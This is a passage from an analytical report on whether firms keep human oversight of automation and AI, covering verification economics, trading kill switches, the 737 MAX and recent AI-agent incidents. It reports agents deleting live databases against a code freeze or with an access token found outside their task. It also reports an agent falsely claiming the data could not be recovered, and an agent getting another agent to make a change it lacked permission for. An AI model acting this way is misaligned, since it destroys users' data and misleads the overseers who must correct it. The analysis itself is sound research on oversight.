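If review costs $100,000 a month, it saves the lender $950,000 net. But the inputs are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If the AI improves until it makes a fault in 0.2 percent of applications, review still catches the same share of faults but prevents only $70,000 of losses, less than it costs. Review breaks even at a fault rate of about 0.29 percent, roughly a tenth of the original rate. Even at the original rate, review costs the lender more than it saves if the lender bears less than about a tenth of the harm.

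Each improvement in reliability weakens the business case for human review, even if the reviewers are as good as ever. This may be the strongest argument for the pessimistic view, because it applies even when managers are sensible and think long-term.

The paper's application of the formula to Knight is much less convincing. It takes a loss of $440 million, assumes a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90 percent chance of spread, and concludes that each software release had a 98 percent chance of failing. Nobody can infer a probability this way from a single disaster, and the figure would mean that nearly every release Knight made ended in catastrophe. The paper also acknowledges that heavy automation may have discouraged Knight from testing, which would violate the assumption that automation doesn't affect the fault rate.

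### Why firms might leave work unchecked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer the fullest economic argument that firms will deploy AI without checking it. In their model, each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

$$c_A = \frac{i}{K} \qquad\qquad c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

Here $i$ is how hard the task is to automate, $K$ is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge, $w$ is the wage, $t$ is how long a mistake takes to show up, and $S$ is the checker's experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad venture investment takes years. Long delays make verification expensive even when the inspection is quick, because somebody has to be responsible for the result until it is known to be right or wrong.

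A firm automates a task when the cost of automating it, $c_A$, is below the wage. It can afford to verify the result when the cost of human verification, $c_H$, is below its verification budget, $B$. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Doubling computing power, $K$, halves the cost of automating every task but leaves the cost of verifying it unchanged, so the zone grows as computing power increases.

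Verification can also become more expensive over time. People learn to check work by doing it in junior jobs, and AI takes over those jobs. In the simplest version of the model, if AI takes half of the junior work and nothing replaces it, the stock of experience eventually halves and the cost of verifying doubles.

Whether a firm deploys AI in the risk zone depends on the "priced liability wedge", $\ell$, which measures how much of the risk from unverified work the firm actually pays for, through lawsuits, insurance or lost reputation. The firm picks the verification budget that minimises

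$$C(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,(1-s(B))\,N$$

where $C(B)$ is spending on verification, $\tau$ is how closely the AI's behaviour matches what people want, $s(B)$ is the share of its work that people can verify, and $N$ is the amount of AI labour. Suppose another $1 million of checking would prevent $3 million of expected harm. A firm that pays for all the harm will buy the checking. A firm that pays for a fifth of it would save only $600,000, so it won't. When $\ell$ is zero, the second term disappears and the firm spends as little as it can. Unverified deployment is then privately rational, however large the damage to others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a separate route to over-automation, in which laid-off workers spend less and most of the lost sales fall on rival firms.

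Three assumptions carry the result:

- *People remain the bottleneck in verification.* If AI systems could check one another reliably, the risk zone would shrink. Catalini and colleagues expect the checker and the system it checks to share blind spots, but they assume the size of this effect and don't estimate it.
- *Verification doesn't raise revenue.* In their full profit equation it does, because only verified work adds to output. The simpler problem above leaves that benefit out. The verification budget therefore collapses only if customers pay as much for unchecked work as for checked work, perhaps because they can't tell the difference.
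- *No firm goes bankrupt.* Risk enters as a steady expected cost, so the model explains why a firm would want to skip verification but cannot show whether firms that skip it take over a market.

Knight doesn't fit the model very well. A second technician could have checked the eighth server with almost no effort, and Knight bore most of the loss itself. Its failure to check had more to do with poor management than with the effort required.

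### Verification as a competitive advantage

Catalini and colleagues also make a case against their own pessimistic result. Once AI makes output cheap, they argue, customers will pay for output they can trust, and firms that can take responsibility for what their AI produces will prosper. They cite ElevenLabs, which launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026. The agent first had to pass a certification that included simulated attacks, which gave insurers a basis for covering its failures.

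Such an advantage could compound. A firm that verifies AI work better has fewer losses, so it pays less for insurance and capital and can deploy more AI than a careless rival. Newcomers can rent the same AI model, but not the decades of records that give old firms in regulated industries a head start. These records show what went wrong, including rejected drafts, near misses and the reasons a senior engineer blocked a release.

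Customers who pay more for verified work reduce $g$, the term in the break-even calculation for the growth a firm gains by dropping oversight. If they pay enough, $g$ turns negative, and firms that drop oversight grow more slowly than firms that keep it, even if they never have an accident.

This reply works best where buyers can tell whether work has been verified and where failures cost the seller money. Catalini and colleagues expect finance and healthcare to automate slowly for this reason. In lightly regulated markets, they expect firms to compete on speed and let others bear the early failures until lawsuits or a ruined reputation force them to add checks. They also warn that buyers who cannot tell verified work from unverified work will drive careful sellers out of the market.

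Even where verification is worth its cost, a firm has a strong incentive to reduce that cost, and the records that make verification valuable also help to automate it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse," in which experts who check an AI's work produce the data that trains their replacements.

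## The case that failures lead to better automation, not more human control

Even a costly automation failure can leave people with less control than they had before. Once engineers know how a system went wrong, they can write a limit or a test that stops the same fault. This fix costs almost nothing to run, while a human reviewer costs a salary every year, so a firm may well respond to the failure by adding more automation. If enough firms do this, each disaster makes automation safer and weakens the case for having people watch it.

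Trading fits this pattern best. In aviation and software, people have regained some control after failures, though in software they may not keep it.

### Trading limits and kill switches

After Knight Capital's 2012 accident, some commentators wanted human market makers back at the New York Stock Exchange. People trade more slowly than computers and are more likely to notice something odd before the losses become unmanageable. In *Why Knight won't be the only one*, Cendrowski (2012) thought this was "simply not going to happen", because it would give up two decades of cheaper and faster trading. He quoted Bernard Donefer, a professor of information systems, who wanted regulators to limit the damage instead, for example by cancelling all trades within a 30-minute window.

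The debate soon centred on two devices. A pre-trade limit checks each order before it leaves the firm and blocks it if it is too large or would push the firm's total position past a ceiling. A kill switch stops all of a firm's orders at once, and a person or a program can trigger it.

The argument for letting a program trigger the kill switch is mostly about speed. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so they would have grown by nearly $150 million while a supervisor took one minute to react. WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?* quotes Lauer, a former high-frequency trader who took part in an SEC discussion after the accident. He argued that people cannot monitor systems this complex and that the industry needed "computers monitoring computers."

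Automatic shut-offs carry their own danger, but this is a poor argument for human control, because a person who pulls the switch withdraws the same buyers from the market, only later. *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, published in October 2013, reported fears that the switches could backfire on the whole market. A market maker that stops suddenly leaves its customers' orders unfilled and its own positions exposed. If several switches trip while prices are falling, buyers leave when sellers most need them. Cendrowski noted that market makers have to stay in the market unless there is a major error, while other fast traders can leave whenever they sense trouble.

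Some faults appear only in live trading, which is a more awkward problem for believers in self-improving automation. Ed Schlesinger, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cendrowski that a firm can check its own code but cannot know beforehand how that code will interact with thousands of other firms' algorithms. If he is right, firms will always fix some faults only after those faults have caused losses.

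European rules in force since 2018 assign some controls to software and others to people. Firms must have a kill function and software that checks each order against pre-trade limits. They must also have staff watching trading in real time, and a person chosen by senior management must approve each new or substantially changed algorithm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS to counter this. When MCAS calculated that the nose was too high, it automatically tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

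The plane had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected the plane, MCAS waited a few seconds and pushed again. A Lion Air flight crashed this way in October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Between the two crashes, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on pilots to override MCAS, telling them to use an existing procedure that cuts power to the stabiliser's motor. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Although the pilots had the authority to override MCAS, they could not practically do so in those conditions.

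Regulators then grounded the plane, in the United States for 20 months. Boeing kept MCAS but changed it:

- It compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It acts once each time the nose rises too high, instead of repeatedly.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot counter it by pulling back on the controls.

Pilots also had to train for MCAS faults in a simulator.

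MCAS stayed on the plane after two crashes that killed 346 people, as the pessimists would predict. But pilots ended up with more control than before, because they knew what MCAS was and could overpower it. Two features of aviation helped. Airlines already pay for two pilots, so better oversight required some extra training but no new salaries. And Boeing could not return the plane to service until the FAA approved it, so a rival with a riskier design could not undercut it in the meantime.

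### Human sign-off at Amazon

The best recent test of whether companies restore human approval after a failure is in software, where AI now writes much of the code. In December 2025 an outage hit one service in one region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, where engineers had been using Kiro, an AI coding agent. A senior employee quoted by The Stack said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the result "entirely foreseeable". GeekWire reported that Amazon blamed a misconfigured access setting and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

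Amazon's retail website fared worse in March 2026, with four serious incidents in a week, including one that left shoppers unable to check out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that at first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a run of incidents. The reference was deleted before the meeting to discuss the document. According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

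Amazon denies that it introduced a new approval rule for AI tools, so the "senior sign-off" may never have been a rule. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

The evidence is better for a broader and shorter-lived tightening. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported a 90-day safety reset covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Treadwell called the measures "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to important changes. Roytburg notes that Amazon had laid off 16,000 corporate workers in January, so it was adding checks while cutting the staff who might perform them.

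It is unclear whether any of the extra checks lasted beyond the 90 days, but the company was soon questioning human review in public. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that human approval of each action "isn't necessarily the gold standard." According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he argued that a person who has to approve an agent's actions repeatedly does a good job, then an okay job, then "pretty quickly" a poor one, much as nurses stop responding to alarms that are usually false.

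Brandwine prefers layers of automatic limits: a ban on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. These limits do not always work, because an agent fixated on deleting a database will look for another route when denied permission. Brandwine reports much better results from telling the agent why deletion would do harm. Hembree (2026), in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*, points out that Amazon sells AI agents, which lose much of their value if a person has to approve every action. That is a reason to be wary of Brandwine's remedy, but his point about tired reviewers is still sound.

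In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) writes in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer used. That principle is hard to reconcile with a special approval rule for AI-assisted code.

### Other firms that changed course

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the programming tool Claude Code, has moved away from human approval without any comparable disaster. When it launched an AI code reviewer, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that approving a change was "still a human call". Anthropic now reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Some codebases still require strict human approval, but in the rest, AI reviewers can approve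 changes, and people check a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90 percent of the Claude Code team's code and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental picture of it.

Clinton argues that human review was never very good and that AI reviewers find more. The share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. He adds that the software company Intercom approves 19 percent of its changes automatically, and that its downtime from faulty changes fell 35 percent while its releases doubled. However, Anthropic sells the product, and other improvements might explain Intercom's results. Clinton also reports a failure. After a model upgrade,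 an agent that lacked permission to change code asked another agent to make the change, and a human reviewer caught it.

Users of such tools are also giving up step-by-step approval. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that from 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions by default use an automatic classifier to judge each action instead of asking the user. AI now enforces engineering standards at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026).

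Many firms have had a reason to increase human control. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, cites a survey suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. Yet human review seems to be eroding. *Agentic Code Review* summarises data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. As teams went from low to high AI use, the median review took more than five times as long, incidents per change more than tripled, and the number of changes merged without review rose 31 percent. More changes went unreviewed because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing.

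Some firms have rehired people, usually because service got worse and not because of a sudden disaster. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. Customers could then reach a person more easily, but Klarna kept delegating more work to the assistant, which by that November was doing the work of 853 agents, according to the company. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts in August 2025 after a new voice bot failed to reduce its staff's workload as expected.

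OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, combined both responses. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It has since described a central system for halting models quickly and a required review before a model moves into wider use.

### Distrusting the machine and blaming the person

Psychology offers some reason to expect people to take back control after an automation failure. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments on how people react to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In the first, participants predicted how well business students had done, based on their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make practice predictions and learned how far off each one was. All participants then chose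 whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

About two thirds of people who had not seen the model at work chose to use it, compared with about a quarter of those who had, even though the model was more accurate than they were. In a different task, people made nearly twice as much error as the model, but seeing it err still put them off using it.

If managers react the same way, a visible failure could lead them to adopt more human control than the evidence justifies. But participants in these experiments lost little by going back to their own judgement, while a company would have to pay people to do the work. A follow-up by the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could make even slight adjustments to its predictions. Firms may therefore be able to restore confidence by adding a small amount of human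 control, whether or not it makes the system safer.

The opposing force is the habit of blaming the person closest to an accident. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such people "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology, even if the operator had little control over it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Uber's fatal test drive in Arizona also fits. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and decided not to charge the company.

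Amazon has explained its outages in a similar way. It attributed the March incident to "user error" and said the cause was unrelated to AI. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, mocked that explanation. Amazon may be right that the access settings were the real fault in December. But a firm that blames its engineer has little reason to reduce the agent's authority.

Brandwine's alternative to human approval raises the same difficulty. Under what he calls "accountability end to end", whoever deploys an agent answers for whatever it does, even if no person was present at the time. This gives engineers a good reason to set tighter permissions where they can, but it makes them a crumple zone for failures they could not have foreseen or stopped. The Next Web reports that IBM applies a harsher phrase, "liability laundering", to human approval itself, because a reviewer who cannot really check the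 work still takes the blame for it.

### When a person should take back control

Neither distrust nor blame tells a firm how much human control it needs. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* treats the question as one of timing. Its premise is that incidents cluster, because an AI agent that gets something wrong may build on the mistake. With a single type of incident, the model comes down to

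$$\lambda(t) = \mu + (1-e)\sum_{t_k<t}\phi(t-t_k)$$

where $\lambda$ is the current rate of incidents, $\mu$ is the base rate, $t_k$ are the times of past incidents, and $\phi$ is the extra risk that each one still adds, which fades over time. Checking effort, $e$, runs from 0 to 1 and weakens the chain from one incident to the next.

Suppose an agent has a base rate of one incident every 100 days on average. Each incident raises the risk by twice the base rate, and this increase halves every ten days. If nobody checks the agent's work, the risk is three times the base rate just after an incident and 1.25 times after 30 days without another. A firm might sensibly put a person in charge on the first day after an incident and return control to the agent on the thirtieth.

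*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* trains a program to make these decisions in a simulation. It weighs the quality of the project against the costs of human work, checking, instability and each handover. The program did better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout. How long it kept a person in charge depended heavily on the assumptions:

| Simulation, starting with the AI in charge | Time under human control |
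|---|---|
| Incidents trigger others half as strongly as in the standard case | 0.9% |
| Standard case | 46.4% |
| Incidents trigger others 1.5 times as strongly | 73.6% |
| Human costs 25% below standard | 76.0% |
| Human costs 25% above standard | 13.7% |

Higher handover costs made whoever started in charge more likely to stay in charge. A company that has already automated and dismissed its reviewers must recruit and train new ones before it can take back control, so under the model it would leave the AI in charge at risk levels where a better-staffed rival would intervene.

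There is some evidence that incidents cluster. Knowing an agent's recent errors improved predictions of later ones in two sets of records, although one test contained only 52 incidents. The simulation, however, assumes the effects of human control. Its supervisor sees every incident at once, and its human is costly but reliable, which Brandwine would dispute.

The model gives a good reason for a temporary measure like Amazon's 90-day reset, because if risk fades after a run of failures, extra checks should fade too. But only the second term in the equation fades. The base rate $\mu$, which includes defects like Knight's that sat in the software for years, stays the same however long the quiet lasts, and no amount of checking reduces it in the simulation. A firm that relaxes its checks after three quiet months is therefore assuming that its failures came from a temporary cluster.

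### What decides the outcome

Some jobs are too fast for people to control. Nobody can approve trading orders that leave in milliseconds, so after Knight's accident the realistic choice was between good automatic limits and bad ones. Pilots have seconds, which can be enough if the machine cannot overpower them. A code change can usually wait an hour for a reviewer, so the main question there is whether human review is worth the expense.

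Suppose a review costs $50 and a firm makes 1,000 changes a week. Reviewing them all costs $2.6 million a year. Clinton says that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the firm's output grew by the same factor, reviewing every change would cost $20.8 million a year. Having people review only the riskiest 5 percent would cost about $1 million, less than the firm paid before AI. Anthropic has reached roughly this compromise. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) says the company aims to reduce manual review without increasing production incidents.

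The compromise depends on knowing which changes are risky. In November 2026 Microsoft's cloud office services failed for about a day, and the FAA halted every departing flight in the United States for more than four hours. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that neither failure has been linked to AI and that both began with a routine change that existing safeguards did not catch. A system that sends only alarming changes to people could easily have let both changes through.

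The source of the fault also affects the response, but less predictably. Investigators found that an automated system on the 737 MAX was badly designed, and Boeing limited what the system could do. When the fault lies in human supervision, a firm can either strengthen the supervision or rely on it less. AWS added a second reviewer after December 2025, while Brandwine, who considers reviewers unreliable, wants fewer human approvals. Since the same diagnosis supports both remedies, a firm has reason to choose the cheaper one unless a regulator or an insurer insists on the other.

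Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that law regularly affects whether people stay involved in automated decisions. They also warn policymakers against assuming that adding a person will make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, since the two together can fail in ways that neither would alone.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a procedure that is meant to make firms consider the cost of bringing people back before they remove them. The procedure, developed at the bank Santander's AI lab, scores a job on the expertise the firm would lose, the firm's ability to recover from a breakdown, its exposure to regulation and the public's trust. The exposure score includes the cost of restoring human oversight later. The weights and thresholds are the researchers' own judgements, not the bank's official policy. The procedure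 also gives a warning when automated tasks make up at least 80 percent of the working time in a process. A human step cancels this warning only if a regulator requires it, not if the firm keeps it by choice and could drop it next quarter.

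## How often automation failures ruin firms

Recent estimates of what firms gain from AI imply that delegation would stop spreading only if it ruined between one firm in 220 and one in 57 each year. Nobody has measured how many firms it actually ruins. The public record consists of a few accidents that regulators or courts examined closely, some recent stories about AI agents, and collected reports of mostly small losses at banks and brokers.

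An accident can destroy a firm, close one of its businesses, or just cost it a lot of money. The outcome depends heavily on how large the loss is relative to the firm's capital and on whether anyone can undo the damage.

### Three brokers and a house buyer

Knight Capital lost its independence after its accident, and General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi business. Four other cases cover the same range of outcomes:

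| Case | Loss relative to the firm's resources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HanMag Securities, 2013 | 231% of equity | Firm destroyed |
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | 17–18% of cash and investments | Business closed |
| Everbright Securities, 2013 | Under 4% of equity, including penalties | Firm survived |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | Under 1% of equity | Firm survived |

HanMag was a small South Korean futures broker. On 12 December 2013, an employee entered a wrong value into its automated trading software, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. The software then divided by zero and began trading at absurd prices. Song (2014) reports in *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* that HanMag lost 46.2 billion won (about $40 million) in 143 seconds and had only 20 billion won of equity.

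HanMag's capital was already impaired before the accident, and senior managers were pushing traders to maximise profit, according to a Korea Exchange director cited by PostTrade 360. The firm was also one of the few market participants without an automatic kill switch.

HanMag might have survived if it could have reversed the trades. Some brokerages returned their gains, but an American hedge fund refused to return 36 billion won, according to The Korea Times (2015). With that money, HanMag's loss would have been about 10 billion won, or half its equity. South Korea's Supreme Court rejected HanMag's claim against the fund years after the firm had gone bankrupt. Bizhankook dates the bankruptcy to February 2015 and reports that a court dissolved the company about 11 years later.

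The Korea Times calls the HanMag accident a "fat finger" mistake, while Song blames a malfunctioning algorithm. Both descriptions are fair, because a person supplied one bad number and the software turned it into 36,100 mistaken orders (HanMag's own count, which Euro2day reprinted from the Financial Times) before anybody could stop it. The accident therefore counts as an automation failure here, but somebody compiling cases from the press could easily file it under human error and miss the only one of these four accidents that destroyed a firm.

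Goldman Sachs had a similar accident four months earlier. On 20 August 2013 it misconfigured new options software, which sent about 16,000 mispriced orders in less than an hour, according to the SEC (2015). The Star (2015) reports that about 1.5 million contracts changed hands within minutes of the market opening and that an employee's response compounded the problem. Exchanges later cancelled many of the trades, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). Goldman paid a $7 million penalty. It had more than $70 billion of equity, so even a loss as large as Knight's would have taken less than 1 percent of it.

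The SEC found Goldman's controls deficient in several ways. Goldman was roughly as careless as HanMag, but it was barely hurt because it was enormous and could get many of its trades cancelled. The firms that such failures ruin are mostly small, and their disappearance does little to change how an industry works.

Everbright, a large state-controlled Chinese broker, was lucky to survive its automation failure. On 16 August 2013 its software generated 23.4 billion yuan of erroneous buy orders, of which 7.27 billion went through, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013). The Shanghai Composite Index rose almost 6 percent in three minutes. Chen (2013) reports in *Error costs Everbright millions* that Everbright had begun designing the system only in June, had used it for fewer than 15 trading days and had never brought the department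 running it under the firm's internal risk controls.

The trading loss was still modest, at about 194 million yuan on that day's closing prices, according to a Bloomberg report, *Everbright at Risk of Fines as China Seeks to Boost Confidence* (2013). The exchange's surveillance system flagged the trades at 11:06, but Everbright did not explain them publicly until 14:19, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*. In the meantime it bet on prices falling again and made 87.2 million yuan, according to CNN Money's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013). The regulator treated this as insider trading, imposed a penalty of 523 million yuan and banned four managers from the securities industry for life. The penalty punished a decision people made after the software had stopped, and it was nearly three quarters of the combined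 loss and penalty. That total was about 717 million yuan, at a firm with more than 20 billion yuan of equity.

It is doubtful that Zillow, an American property website, belongs on the list. Its Zillow Offers business used price forecasts to buy homes for resale. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow wrote down the homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter. It had $3.2 billion in cash and investments (Zillow, 2021). It closed Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its staff.

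Zillow's home buying went on for months, and managers could have stopped it on any day, so this was not a case of runaway software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) attributes the failure to Zillow's struggle to read an overheated housing market. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected. Managers misjudged how far to trust a forecast. The case belongs in a discussion of over-delegation, but anyone who counts it as an automation failure should also count every fund that lost money on a bad model.

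### What AI agents have destroyed so far

The best-known accidents with AI agents involve deleted data, and the first press reports have been unreliable about how much the victims lost.

In July 2025 SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. By SaaStr's account, after nine days of work the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, even though SaaStr had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr had no means of enforcing the freeze. The agent also produced false messages stating that the data could not be recovered, but SaaStr got it back. Replit announced fixes within 72 hours, including separate databases for testing and live use. SaaStr stayed in business and spoke fairly well of Replit's response.

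PocketOS came closer to real trouble. It makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 a Cursor coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. Its founder tells the story in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

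1. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. It found an access token, in effect a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.
3. One command with that token deleted the live database in nine seconds. Railway kept the ordinary backups in the same volume, so they went too.
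4. PocketOS fell back on a copy three months old. The next morning its customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote this about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it within days, as Crane confirmed in a message of 27 April quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explaining that the company also keeps off-site backups for disasters and that the customer has all its data again. Railway now delays every such deletion by 48 hours. The two companies still disagree about the token. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to restrict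 what a token could do. Abdelwahab maintains that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" among the consequences. This was true on the Saturday but no longer true by the Monday, so a researcher who relied on the entry would record a much worse accident than actually happened.

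The third story probably does not involve an AI agent. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, after the production company Mastiff gave it access to a server. TV4, the broadcaster, blamed human error and a failed backup. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that the first denial ruled out only an agent acting on its own. Five days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involvement. TV4 has a stake in that finding, but Aftonbladet's unnamed sources are weak evidence against it, so the case should not be counted. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the series again, and its launch has been delayed from November to 2027.

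The firms all survived these accidents because, as in Goldman's case, someone could reverse them. SaaStr and PocketOS both recovered using copies they had not known they could use. An agent with authority to trade or pay suppliers would be more dangerous, because money that has left the firm is hard to get back, as HanMag discovered.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents, so it has a reason to count generously. These cases are a good place to start looking for ruined firms, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many firms used agents and came to no harm.

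### A few losses make up most of the total

Records that cover every loss at a known group of firms are more useful for estimating rates than famous accidents. Park (2022) reports one such set from South Korea's financial regulator. Over five years, 29 brokers had 1,136 errors in the systems that customers use to trade from home or by phone, with total damages of 26.8 billion won. That is about eight errors per broker per year at an average of roughly $17,000 each, which makes them a routine expense.

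The average is still misleading, because HanMag alone lost 46.2 billion won in 143 seconds, about 1.7 times the damage from all 1,136 errors combined. Annual totals can vary widely even without a catastrophe. Six of the largest brokers paid 9.1 billion won in compensation for such errors in 2020, more than nine times as much as the year before, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Last Year, Compensation Amount Increased More Than 9 Times Due to Errors*.

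This distribution of losses is heavy-tailed, meaning that most losses are small and a few are so large that they make up most of the total. *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) found the same pattern in a database of about 12,000 cyber events. Among events with cost figures, the mean cost was about $6 million and the median was $170,000. The typical incident cost a firm around 0.4 percent of its yearly revenue, far too little to ruin it.

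Those two numbers are enough for a rough picture of the tail. Suppose costs follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

If losses follow a lognormal curve, a ratio of about 35 gives $\sigma \approx 2.7$. Only 9 percent of incidents then cost more than the mean, and the costliest 1 percent account for about 63 percent of total losses. A firm that has had five incidents has a 62 percent chance of never having had one that cost as much as the mean. Real losses can have a heavier tail than a lognormal curve, in which case past losses are an even poorer guide to the worst future loss.

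Banks have collected loss data for longer than anyone else, but their data don't isolate losses caused by automation. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gathered about 47,000 losses of at least €10,000 that 89 banks suffered in 2001. "Business disruption and system failures" made up around 1 percent of the losses by number and less than 3 percent by value. That category leaves out some software failures. The committee's scheme puts a malfunctioning trading model under "execution, delivery and process management", together with typing errors and missed deadlines, and that category accounted for nearly 30 percent of the money lost. Automation's share of the money lost could be almost anywhere between about 3 and 30 percent.

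The data also come from banks that survived to answer the survey. They can be used to estimate how often surviving banks have accidents and what an ordinary one costs, but they leave out the accidents that ended a firm. The loss records that banks pool through the industry association ORX have the same gap.

### Ruined firms that nobody counted

Small private firms may fail without anyone connecting the failure to automation. Zillow had to tell its investors about its losses, and brokers answer to regulators, but a private company with ten employees has no such duty. If an agent wipes the company's customer records and the company closes two months later, the public record may show only an insolvency.

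Accounts of these accidents tend to come from people whose companies survived them. SaaStr and Crane had companies to promote and suppliers to put pressure on, and both had large audiences online. Less prominent victims leave less evidence. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the user johanstivenrengifo reports that an AI agent asked to look into a connection error deleted the database and a disk with about 400 megabytes of backups from a live system. The thread is marked "Solved" but has no replies, so it is unclear whether the user recovered any data.

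Press attention, by contrast, inflates the count. Stories about a rogue AI spread more widely than stories about a failed backup, as the Swedish series shows, and reporters rarely correct them later. This bias probably inflates the number of accidents more than the number of ruined firms, since a bankruptcy is fairly easy to check.

Calculating a yearly rate from the two ruined trading firms requires knowing how many comparable firms were running comparable systems, and for how long. Those figures are missing. The *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014), from South Korea's Financial Services Commission, comes close to providing the number of firms. It estimates that algorithms accounted for about 40 percent of trading in the type of option that ruined HanMag, but that share could have come from ten firms or from sixty.

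### A rough rate for trading firms

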